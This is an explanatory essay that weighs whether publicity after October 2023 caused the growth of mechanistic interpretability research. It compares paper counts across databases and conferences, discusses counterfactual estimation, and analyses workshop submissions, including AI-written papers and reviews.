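# Measuring whether publicity grew mechanistic interpretability research after 2023

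## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers, often billions of them, that an automatic training process sets. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every number in the network but don't know what any of them means.

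The researcher Chris Olah coined the field's name, which first appeared in public in 2020. From October 2023, widely noticed papers, demonstrations and essays introduced the field to people outside it, and over the same years its papers, workshops and applicants multiplied. The claim that the publicity produced the research has several parts, and most of the available numbers are relevant to only one of them.

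### What a finding looks like

Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, reads the sequence A B A B A and predicts B. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a running record for each position in the text and has components, called attention heads, that copy information from one position to another. To make this prediction, one head adds the preceding symbol to each position's record, so the record at B now includes "preceded by A". Another head, working at the final A, gives most weight to positions whose record includes a preceding A. Those positions contain B, so the head copies B forward as the prediction.

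Researchers call heads of the second kind induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use them to illustrate a mechanistic explanation in the strict sense, one that identifies causes inside the network and shows how they turn input into output. Researchers can test this explanation by switching the heads off and checking whether the prediction fails. Nanda, who worked on the finding at Anthropic, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that the team first found the mechanism in tiny two-layer models and then in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The explanation is still partial because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, it does not explain how the model recognizes that the text is a repeating pattern.

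The terms "feature" and "circuit" recur in the field's papers, and the definitions here follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that goes with some concept, such as the color red, and that changes the network's behavior when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that performs a particular computation. The two cooperating heads described above form a circuit.

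A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that extracts features from the network being studied. Researchers use one because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so examining neurons one at a time is misleading. The autoencoder learns to approximate the studied network's internal activity values, *h*, as *Dz*. The columns of *D* are a large dictionary of candidate features, and *z* lists how strongly each is present, with nearly all entries zero. Several of the publicity moments after October 2023 concerned features that researchers had found this way.

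### The field before October 2023

The field was small. In the same interview, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin estimated that it had probably a handful of people around 2020 and potentially hundreds by 2025. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarized discussions among the researchers then active, who worked at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind or independently. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an estimate that about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI, using any method, in 2022. Only some of them worked on interpretability, and the estimate leaves out academics who studied it for other reasons.

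The field was also immature. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) described a relatively detailed understanding of image networks but only the beginnings of one for language models. In February 2023, Nanda said on AXRP that "we're currently just kind of bad at everything." Nanda was then an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field, so people were deliberately enlarging it before the publicity began.

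Much of the work was never published in a journal. Olah and colleagues published first in an online magazine, Distill, and then on Anthropic's website. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said it would probably never write papers about some of them. As late as April 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), which called itself the first comprehensive review, described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blog posts and lists. Other work came out as preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review. The field did not get its first academic workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a conference, until July 2024. Researchers who studied language models from a linguistic perspective had run a workshop since 2018, and some of their work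 would count as mechanistic interpretability today.

Counts of formal publications are therefore low. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability among the 12,121 main-track papers (full papers that a conference itself accepts) at five large AI conferences in 2023. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports 3 publications under the term in the Web of Science database for 2022 and 9 for 2023. Counts like these miss most of what the early field produced. They would also rise if the same people did the same amount of work but began sending it to conferences.

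### Three claims inside one

The claim that publicity made mechanistic interpretability grow says that the field grew, that it grew relative to surrounding research, and that publicity caused the growth.

Showing that the field grew requires counting the same thing by the same rule in different years. Khanbayov and Kurban count 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Most possible errors come from how papers are classified. A search term may catch papers that only mention the field in passing, or researchers may start to call work "mechanistic interpretability" that they would have done anyway under another name. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's money and social standing now give older interpretability researchers a reason to relabel their work this way.

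Showing that mechanistic interpretability grew faster than the research around it requires comparing its paper count with that of other research. The same five conferences accepted 19,800 papers in 2025, so a topic could have gained many papers while keeping the same share of the total. The total is a crude baseline, and other topics that depend on language models are a better one because their researchers had the same new material to work with.

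Showing that publicity caused the growth requires a different kind of evidence, because a field can outgrow its neighbors for other reasons, such as its methods starting to work or one funder taking an interest. Publicity could also have mattered without any relative growth, by keeping the field from shrinking. But people cite publicity to explain the field's excess growth, so the claim is much less interesting if there was none.

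Evidence that publicity caused the growth would include a break from the earlier trend a plausible time after a burst of publicity, no similar break in comparable topics that got no press, and reports from newcomers that the coverage brought them in. Growth that began before the coverage would count against the claim, as would equal growth in topics little known outside the field.

### The research that would have happened anyway

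The effect of publicity in a given year is the amount of research that took place with the publicity, *Y*₁, minus the amount that would have taken place without it, *Y*₀. Only *Y*₁ appears in the data. *Y*₀ is the counterfactual, and arguments about the size of the effect are nearly always about how to estimate *Y*₀.

A rising publication curve contains only *Y*₁, the counts observed with the publicity. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports Web of Science counts of 3, 9 and 23 for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The count had already tripled between 2022 and 2023, and hardly any publication dated 2023 can be a result of attention that began in October of that year. If the count would have tripled again without the publicity, *Y*₀ for 2024 is 27, four more than the observed count, which would mean that publicity slowed the field down. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion in either direction,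 but they show that the estimated effect can change sign with the assumption about *Y*₀, which the curve does not contain.

One way to estimate *Y*₀ is to find topics that were on the same path and did not get the attention. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, did this for more than 11,000 topics whose leading researchers had won a prize. They matched each with five topics from the same discipline that had grown indistinguishably, year by year, for the ten years before the prize. Their measure of the gap in year *t* is

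Δₜ = log *Y*ₜ − log *Ỹ*ₜ

where *Y*ₜ is the prizewinning topic's figure and *Ỹ*ₜ the average of its matches. The gap opened the year after the prize. For papers it reached 0.335 after ten years, and since e^0.335 is about 1.40, that means 40% more papers than the matched topics produced. Jin and colleagues still describe the link as non-causal, because prize committees do not choose topics at random.

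If attention had raised mechanistic interpretability's 2025 output by the same 40%, the 100 main-track papers would have been about 71 without it, and most of the rise from 13 would still need another explanation. This is only a rough guide, because a scientific prize differs from a viral demonstration and the real effect could be larger or smaller. The method is also poorly suited to mechanistic interpretability, because it relies on ten years of prior history and the field had had its name for only about three years when the publicity started.

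Another way is to find an accident that removes the publicity and leaves everything else in place. The sociologist David Phillips did this in a study announced by the University of California, San Diego (UCSD 1991). Articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the *New York Times* had covered received 73% more scientific citations in their first year than uncovered articles of the same category in the same issue. A strike in 1978 made it possible to test whether this was only because the newspaper's editors chose more important articles. During the strike, they went on choosing articles and printing a reduced edition of record, but the newspaper did not sell copies to the public. If the editors' choices alone explained the difference, the articles chosen during the strike should also have received more citations. According to UCSD, the comparison ruled that explanation out.

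Mechanistic interpretability has had no such strike, so anyone who might have joined the field could read the same posts and articles on the same day. The outcome is also different in kind, because moving into a new field can take a scientist a year, far longer than citing an article.

### How the causes connect

At least four things directly promote research in this field: publicity, funding, tools and the spread of language models. They also promote one another, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of publicity.

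Language models are the earliest cause in the chain. They gave researchers something worth explaining, and Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the field's momentum to them, arguing that more consequential models create more pressure to understand them. But language models also made journalists interested in AI, made funders more willing to spend, and prompted engineers to build software for studying them. Publicity and research would therefore have grown together even if publicity had no effect on research.

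Funding pays for researchers' time and for tools that make the field easier to enter. Barez and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders that researchers have already trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and released, so newcomers don't have to train their own. Publicity can also produce funding, as when a donor reads a magazine feature and decides to give. Such a grant is an intermediate cause and part of publicity's effect, so subtracting it would make publicity look weaker than it was. The analysis must subtract any grant that the funder had settled on before the publicity, because that grant is a rival explanation. The two kinds of grant may look identical in a database, and only the date and the funder's reasons distinguish them.

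Research also produces publicity, since a larger field gives journalists more results to write about. It is hard to isolate the effect of publicity when a paper brings both attention and a usable method. Suppose a hundred people take up sparse autoencoders after a famous paper about them. Some did so because they had heard of the paper, while others did so because the method worked and would have used it even if the paper had circulated only among specialists. Counting all hundred doesn't show how many people were in each group.

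### Which indicators should move first

Indicators of growth measure different things, and publicity should affect some sooner than others. The intervals below are rough estimates based on how long each step takes.

| What it registers | Typical indicators | Expected delay after a publicity moment |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Web searches, page views, video views | Days to weeks |
| Entry | Course sign-ups, applications to mentorship programs | Weeks to months, depending on the next deadline |
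| Output | Blog posts and preprints, then workshop papers, then main-track papers | A few months for posts, a year or more for main-track papers |
| Employment | Job advertisements, then staff numbers | Months to years, depending on budgets |

Interest takes no effort from the reader, so it responds fastest to publicity but is the weakest evidence that research grew. Applications take an evening or a week of work. They show how many people want to enter the field, while the number of places a program fills depends on its funding and its supply of mentors. Employment depends even more directly on budgets, and a lab with money may advertise jobs before any newcomer has published.

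Any effect of publicity on the number of papers would appear late, because research takes months and conferences meet roughly half a year after submission. The 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, closed its submissions in September 2023, so publicity from October onward cannot have prompted any of its papers. Newcomers should take even longer, since many must first learn how to do research. In the study by Jin and colleagues, 46% of the people who entered a prizewinning topic were publishing for the first time. Established researchers can switch topics within a few months, or relabel their existing work almost immediately. A jump in papers before any jump in applications therefore suggests that the papers came from established researchers or from work already under way.

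A big grant or an impressive new model would lead to much the same sequence of curiosity, then applications, then papers. Observing that sequence is therefore only weak evidence that publicity caused the growth. If main-track papers rose before interest did, that would be strong evidence against publicity as the cause.

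## Counting the papers

Counts of mechanistic interpretability papers from 2024 range from 23 to 257, and the differences need not come from errors. The total depends on where a researcher draws the field's boundary, which database they search, what they count as one paper and which date they give it. Some of these choices also change the measured growth from year to year, which matters more here because the claim about publicity is about growth.

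### Where the field ends

"Mechanistic" has at least four meanings in interpretability research, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The narrow technical sense covers research that identifies causes inside the network, such as the work on induction heads. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes the network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers research from the community that formed around Olah's work and around worries about AI risk. The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI models. Four invented papers show how much the count depends on which meaning is used.

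| Invented paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists train a small classifier to read grammar off a model's internal activity (a method called probing) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same linguists alter that activity and show that the model's prediction changes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fellow in an AI safety program lists the features a sparse autoencoder finds, without altering any | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
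| The same fellow tests how a model answers reworded questions, without looking inside it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A keyword search can't apply the narrow cultural sense, because that sense depends on who wrote the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered research through that community or through the wider effort to make AI safe, and to the older language-processing community if the lead authors have close ties to that community's conferences. Insiders didn't draw the line by technique either. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed activation patching (copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but it excluded from the field a well-known paper that uses the technique to edit a model.

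Some researchers select papers by method instead of by the field's name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, includes work on circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. It leaves out explanations that treat the model as a black box. It covers work from 2018 onward, starting two years before the field's name appeared in public, so it can include early papers that a search for the name would miss. But researchers have to keep the list of methods up to date, and adding a new method partway through a series of counts looks like growth.

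Citations can also help define which papers to count. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, started with documents that summarized progress in AI safety, then looked for clusters of papers, linked by citations, that held many relevant publications. This method can work even when researchers use different terms. In mechanistic interpretability, however, it would probably group papers by community instead of by method. Papers that don't cite one another tend to end up in different clusters, and language-processing researchers complained publicly that the newcomers weren't citing their earlier work.

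Papers can also be counted by how their authors classify them. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used the tracks to which authors submit papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing. Both have had an interpretability and analysis track since 2020. The number of papers in that track rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, an increase of 78%, or about 21% a year. The track covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, including studies of their robustness and limitations, so many of the 160 would not count as mechanistic in either technical sense.

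Mosbach and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a paper's track from its title and abstract. In two extra tests of how well it recognized interpretability papers, it was right 78% and 88% of the time. Some of the errors are the classifier's own, but the team points out that a paper can plausibly belong to several tracks.

Language models now make it practical to classify every paper at a conference. In one public dataset, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by three general machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety research and 657 of those as interpretability. The classification depended on a paper's purpose, so the model put explainability work that had little to do with the safety of advanced AI in a different class, along with work on truthfulness and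 reliability.

### How a change of label looks like growth

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka describe two problems with keyword searches. The first, "exclusion", is that a search misses papers that belong to the field but don't use its name. The second, "broadness", is that it picks up papers that use similar words about something else, since biologists, physicists and engineers all write about mechanistic explanations. Broadness was worst in PubMed, the medical database, where most results concerned medicine, such as a study that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumor.

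A little algebra shows when these faults matter. Let *N* be the true number of papers in the field, *R* the fraction of them that the search finds, and *P* the fraction of the search results that really belong. Exclusion lowers *R* and broadness lowers *P*. The search then returns

*C* = *N* × *R* / *P*

papers, and the growth ratio, a later count divided by an earlier one, is

*C*₂ / *C*₁ = (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*R*₂ / *R*₁) × (*P*₁ / *P*₂).

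A search that misses the same share of papers every year still gives the correct growth rate. If it finds only a fifth of them each year, its counts are far too low, but the error cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's.

Label adoption, the renaming of work that researchers would have done anyway, raises *R* and the count with it, so it doesn't cancel. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers for 2023 and 27 for 2024, a ratio of 2.1. Nobody has measured what share of the field's papers carried the label, but if it was 40% in the first year and 60% in the second, the label accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the research itself grew by a factor of only about 1.4.

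The share has probably risen. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language-processing researchers adopted the term to signal that they were part of the mechanistic community's conversation. Sparse methods are an example of older work under another name. Language-processing researchers had published on sparse representations since 2018, and Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders set off a burst of follow-up papers. A search for the field's name would find many of the follow-ups but hardly any of the earlier papers.

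Something similar happened in the wider field of explainable AI. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. The reviewers suggested that the topic may have been less popular then, or that authors were not yet using terms such as "explainable AI". They also found that the number of papers in their whole set rose steadily, whereas an earlier review had reported exponential growth.

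A count is too low if it misses papers that aren't labeled as mechanistic interpretability, but widening the search to catch them also brings in unrelated papers. The interpretability researcher Alice Rigg compiled a list of submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference by searching for about ten terms, including "feature" and "sparse", and skimming some 4,000 titles. The wider terms turned up relevant papers whose titles don't mention mechanistic interpretability, but also a paper on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity and another on recommending music. Even after choosing entries by title, Rigg marked nine of the first 97 as not interpretability.

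Rigg also said of one submission that "circuit analysis is so 2023". Researchers change techniques quickly, so a search for one technique could show a decline while the field grew.

Removing false hits is easier than finding missed papers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a study of interpretability in language processing, started from 14,676 papers that matched its search queries. A language model classified 2,009 of them, about one in seven, as relevant. One author then checked a random sample of 100 papers by hand, and 96% of those the model had classified as relevant were relevant. *P* was therefore high after filtering, but *R* remains unknown because the check could not sample papers that the queries had missed.

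### What each database holds

*Unboxing the Black Box* reports 3 records for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024 from a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a subscription index of journals and selected conference proceedings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged the results accurate but sparse. For 2024, a search for "mechanistic interpretation" and "machine learning" returned 5 records, "interpretable machine learning" returned 960, and "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963. The largest of the four counts for 2024 is almost 400 times the smallest, though all four come from the same database.

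The series of 3, 9 and 23 is also less reliable than it looks. The three counts add up to 35 records, but elsewhere the article reports only 24 in total for the same phrase on April 17, 2025. It also gives 23 as the 2024 result for a narrower search that required the words "machine learning". Some of the yearly searches may date from May 2025, and indexes continually add older papers, so records added between the searches might explain part of the gap. Anyone who cites these numbers should give the exact search and the date it was run.

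For their main charts, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka used Scopus, a similar index, and included preprints. The field's natural database is arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post preprints. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an essay built on a table of events, grants and paper counts, gives these totals by the year in which authors submitted their preprints:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
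|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 34 | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |

The query looked in titles and abstracts for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing, within selected subject categories. An earlier version also included the bare word "interpretability". That word matched so much general machine learning that dropping it cut the count to a fraction of what it had been. (The 657 preprints of 2025 have nothing to do with the 657 conference papers in the language model's classification. The numbers match by chance.)

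The early part of this series is hard to interpret because language-processing researchers were using probing years before the field got its name in 2020. Most of the 34 preprints from 2020 must therefore be probing papers or papers that use "sparse autoencoder" in an older sense. If papers that use the field's name make up a larger share of the later results, *P* has risen, and the series understates how fast the named field grew. Label adoption makes the series overstate that growth, and no one knows which effect is larger.

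None of these databases covers work published only on the web, and collections that follow citations have the same weakness. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 safety papers and gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then picked out those clearly about AI safety. The collection grew to nearly 4,000 papers. When it went public, it contained nothing from Distill, where Olah's team had published the field's founding articles, and lacked two papers from Anthropic's interpretability site.

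Counts of academic papers miss the most research in the early years. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, researchers in the mechanistic community shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because they feared the results would help make AI more capable. The mechanistic community then began to publish in academic venues.

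The move from forums to arXiv makes it hard to attribute growth to publicity. It adds preprints without any new research, and it began only months before the publicity, so the two effects would look alike in yearly counts.

### One piece of research, several papers

The same research can appear as a blog post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. Adding up all of these counts it four times, but counting only one type records some work late and misses work that never appeared in that form. In the first 97 entries of Rigg's list, a dozen submissions carry the note "repost", meaning that Rigg had already seen the work elsewhere, and one of those notes adds that the work was a year old. If the conference accepted that paper, it counts toward 2025 in a series of main-track papers and toward an earlier year in a series of preprints.

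Khanbayov and Kurban count only main-track papers, excluding workshops and Findings, a companion publication for papers that narrowly miss the main program of a language-processing conference. They acknowledge that this may undercount young topics, which often appear first at workshops. But each piece of research normally appears in the main track only once, after full review.

Their labels come from software that picks out the phrases closest in meaning to a paper's title and to any keywords its authors supplied. They then merge variant spellings. The counts depend heavily on how broadly labels are merged. In 2025, 3,720 papers at the five conferences had a keyword containing "language model", but only about 1,296 had the standard label "large language models". Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has about 1,202 papers with its subtopics and 595 without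 them.

The figure of 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability appears to count a single label, so it would presumably exclude a paper whose keywords mention only sparse autoencoders. The label appeared at three of the five conferences. The other two may have had little such work, or researchers there may have used different words for it. Khanbayov and Kurban warn that vocabulary differs between conferences.

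Conference papers are also dated later than the work they describe. The ICLR 2024 deadline fell in 2023, and NeurIPS takes submissions in May and meets in December, so its 2024 papers describe work finished by the middle of that year. A preprint dated 2024 can come from any month up to December. In a field that doubles every year, moving the window by six months changes the count by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two.

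### Why the counts for 2024 differ

The three yearly series for the field use different databases, search terms and dates.

| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Web of Science records with the phrase | 9 | 23 | – |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Main-track papers with the label, five conferences | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | Preprints that match any of three terms | 125 | 257 | 657 |

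The numbers 23 and 27 are close mostly by luck. Web of Science covers thousands of journals that Khanbayov and Kurban left out, and they took their papers directly from the conferences instead of from an index. The two sets may share few papers.

The gap between 27 and 257 is more informative, and a good part of it comes from how broadly the field is defined. The language model that classified papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS labeled 370 of the 2024 papers as AI safety. Across all years, 28% of its safety papers were about interpretability. If that share held in 2024, about 104 of the 370 were about interpretability, almost four times the 27 papers labeled "mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences.

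That difference arose because the model included papers that a search for the label would miss. The lists of papers can't explain it, since Khanbayov and Kurban have 8,933 papers from those three conferences in 2024 and the classified dataset has 8,905. The figure of 104 is approximate because interpretability's share of safety papers changed over time, but the true number can't exceed 370.

Much of the remaining difference arises because one count covers preprints and the other covers accepted papers. These conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and researchers post many of the rejected papers as preprints. At an acceptance rate of 25%, 27 accepted papers imply about 108 submissions, but fewer distinct papers, since some would be resubmissions. Preprints also include workshop papers and work that nobody sent to a conference. The arXiv query adds papers on probing and sparse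 autoencoders that don't use the field's name. The 257 preprints also include some from late 2024 that reached a conference only in 2025, if at all.

So 27 and 257 can both be right, because they measure different things. As evidence about publicity, the preprint series responds faster and has larger counts, but the move away from forums affects it more. The conference series has one firm standard for what counts as a paper, but it lags by up to a year.

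### What holds under every method

The number of mechanistic interpretability papers that appeared in 2024 depends on the definition used, and counts under reasonable definitions differ by a factor of ten. The growth ratios are much closer together. From 2023 to 2024, the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.6 in Web of Science, 2.1 at the five conferences and 2.1 on arXiv.

With counts this small, chance alone could produce differences of that size. A standard approximation treats each year's count as partly random, as acceptance decisions are, and gives the logarithm of the ratio between counts *a* and *b* a standard error of √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). The resulting 95% ranges for the ratio are 1.2 to 5.5 for Web of Science, 1.1 to 4.0 for the conferences and 1.7 to 2.5 for arXiv. All three series are compatible with the number of papers doubling, and the two smaller ones with almost anything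 from slight growth to a quadrupling.

Both series that reach 2025 grew faster from 2024 to 2025 than in the year before. The ratio for that period is 3.7 at the conferences (range 2.4 to 5.7) and 2.6 on arXiv (range 2.2 to 3.0). Neither count separates new research from papers that AI drafting made easier to write.

Growth also began well before October 2023. The arXiv count rose from 34 in 2020 to 81 in 2022, though 2021 was the weakest year. The wider group of papers that Mosbach and colleagues followed grew by 78% between 2020 and 2023, and almost none of that growth can be due to later publicity. All the methods indicate that the field was already growing, roughly doubled in 2024 and then grew faster still.

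Label adoption could conceivably explain all of the growth from 13 papers in 2023 to 100 in 2025. If research did not increase, the five conferences would have to have accepted about 100 such papers in 2023, with only 13 of them carrying the label. ACL and EMNLP alone had 160 papers in their interpretability tracks that year, so there was plenty of work to relabel.

If researchers had mainly swapped one label for another, use of the older label should have fallen. Khanbayov and Kurban saw no comparable topic shrink as mechanistic interpretability grew. Use of the plain keyword "interpretability" peaked at 4.4 times its 2022 level in the following three years. However, one paper can have both keywords, so some of this rise may come from papers newly labeled "mechanistic interpretability".

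The language model's classification gives a stronger test because it was based on each paper's subject and did not depend on a particular phrase. It found 215 safety papers of any kind from 2019 through 2023. Even if all of those were about interpretability, 442 of the 657 interpretability papers it found would still date from 2024 or later. Interpretability papers therefore averaged at most 43 a year from 2019 through 2023 and at least 147 a year from 2024 through 2026, although the 2026 data lack NeurIPS.

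A model that reads abstracts can still misclassify familiar work that researchers have learned to describe in the language of AI safety. The conferences also grew over the same years. Even so, relabeling work under the field's name can't alone explain a rise that large.

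## Reading the workshop figures

Workshop submissions give an earlier and fuller picture than main-track counts, because authors can submit four-page papers on unfinished work and the total includes papers that reviewers reject. The field's main series, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, took place at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. Three of its program chairs report that submissions more than doubled from each workshop to the next (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*).

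| Edition | Submission deadline | Submissions | Yearly growth since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | May 29, 2024 | 143 | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | August 22, 2025 | 320 | 1.9 times |
| ICML 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 801 | 3.6 times |

The deadlines were unevenly spaced, so the last column converts each rise into a yearly growth factor, (later count / earlier count)^(1/years). The second deadline was August 22, 2025 (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), 450 days after the first, which gives (320/143)^(1/1.23), or about 1.9. The third, announced in the workshop's newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), came 259 days later, which gives (801/320)^(1/0.71), or about 3.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the approximation used earlier for paper counts gives 95% ranges of 1.6 to 2.3 for the first period and 3.0 to 4.4 for the second.

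Still, converting eight and a half months of growth to a yearly rate exaggerates any short burst. The two ICML editions are safer to compare because both deadlines fell in May, around the time authors finish their NeurIPS papers. Between those editions, submissions grew by a factor of 5.6 in just under two years, or a factor of 2.4 per year.

All three deadlines came after October 2023, so the workshop has no earlier trend to compare against. Its totals can show that the field grew during the publicity, but not whether the publicity changed the pace of growth.

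### Papers written by AI

AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper. A person can now prompt a coding agent to run experiments and write them up, then submit the result. Arditi and colleagues, who are specialists in the subject, noticed the effect while reading hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition. They often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed.

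To measure the problem, they ran every submission and review from the three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text whose chief executive gave them the credits. They followed a method that the chairs of a position paper track had used at NeurIPS (2026). The detector cuts a paper into passages, by default of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's AI score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. A score of 100% means that every passage looks at least partly AI-written, though a person may still have written many of the sentences.

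The NeurIPS chairs tested the detector before relying on it. They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. They then took a 100-word extract from each of ten of those papers and had a language model alter it. The detector flagged text that the model had written from a one-sentence plan, but none of the extracts that the model had only proofread or lightly edited. It also missed every extract in which the model had supplied 20% of the text or less. Ten extracts are a small sample, and the results depend on the settings. The share of position papers scoring 90% or more was 42.7% with the default passages and 12.7% with passages of about 100 words.

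More fundamentally, the detector responds to style. Arditi and colleagues point out that it can't show whether AI did the rest of the research. A paper could score high because a model drafted the text, even if a scientist ran every experiment by hand, and an agent's report could score low if someone rewrote it in their own words. The scores therefore measure AI writing, which overlaps only partly with worthless work.

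The overlap seems considerable. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had under a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-written. AI scores rose steadily with each lower tier and were highest among rejected papers. Papers that read as heavily AI-written were accepted much less often than those that read as human-written.

Part of this pattern is circular. Before review, the chairs ran two automated screens, one for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and one for invented references. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions this way, and those 59 were bound to have high AI scores because Pangram had helped to select them. The lower acceptance rate among papers that went to review is better evidence, although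 some reviewers may have marked papers down for sounding like AI.

AI-written reviews had the opposite bias, giving heavily AI-written papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. On 24 such papers that received both kinds of review, Arditi and colleagues found that the AI-written review scored 1.38 points higher on average. In 2024 almost every review read as human-written, but by 2026 half had at least one passage flagged as AI-written and 17% were flagged throughout. The number of accepted papers is therefore also becoming a weaker check on quality.

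### Counting again without the doubtful papers

Arditi and colleagues give two other figures that help readers judge how much of the growth to discount. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Papers whose first author was also first author of another submission to the same edition rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Both groups had higher AI scores than the average submission.

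These percentages make it possible to recalculate the growth between the two ICML editions under different rules.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2026 | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | 5.6 |
| All except the 59 papers that the chairs rejected before review in 2026 | 143 | 742 | 5.2 |
| Different first authors | about 137 | 675 to 725 | about 5 |
| Papers with two or more authors | about 130 | about 609 | 4.7 |
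| Papers with two or more authors, none of them by a repeat first author | about 121 | about 457 | 3.8 |

The first-author row shows that the rise did not come from a few prolific people. In 2026 about 649 papers came from people who were first author only once. The remaining 152 came from between 26 people (if each submitted six) and 76 (if each submitted two). The last row is calculated as if no paper was both solo-authored and by a repeat first author. Some surely were, so the 2026 figure is too low and the real ratio is probably somewhat higher.

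Solo papers account for about 27% of the added submissions. Excluding them lowers the ratio from 5.6 to 4.7, but this correction is rough and errs in both directions. It keeps every AI-written paper with two or more listed authors, along with any growth that mechanistic interpretability shares with the rest of machine learning. It also removes sound papers by people who work alone. A newcomer who heard about the field from a magazine feature and has no lab or supervisor is quite likely to submit alone, so the correction may remove some of the people whom publicity brought in.

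However, many solo papers probably have nothing to do with interest in mechanistic interpretability. In a comment on the analysis by Arditi and colleagues, a reader reported that single-author papers at TMLR, a journal covering all of machine learning, had increased 13-fold in one year. TMLR responded by limiting people who only write alone to two submissions a year, or four if they are active reviewers or editors. A similar rule at the workshop would lower its total even if the amount of research did not fall.

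AI writing could also explain why growth sped up. If submissions had kept growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, the 2026 edition would have received about 510 papers instead of 801. The NeurIPS chairs' figures for another track, datasets and evaluations, give some idea of how many of the extra papers AI might explain. In samples of 996 submissions from each year, the share with AI scores of 50% or more rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

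Suppose the workshop's submissions had the same mix. Excluding those papers would leave about 302 for 2025 and 451 for 2026, a growth rate of 1.8 times a year with no acceleration. Excluding only papers with scores of 90% or more (0.8% and 9.3% in the same track) would leave about 317 and 727, and the growth rate would still be 3.2 times a year. The result depends almost entirely on how much AI writing disqualifies a paper.

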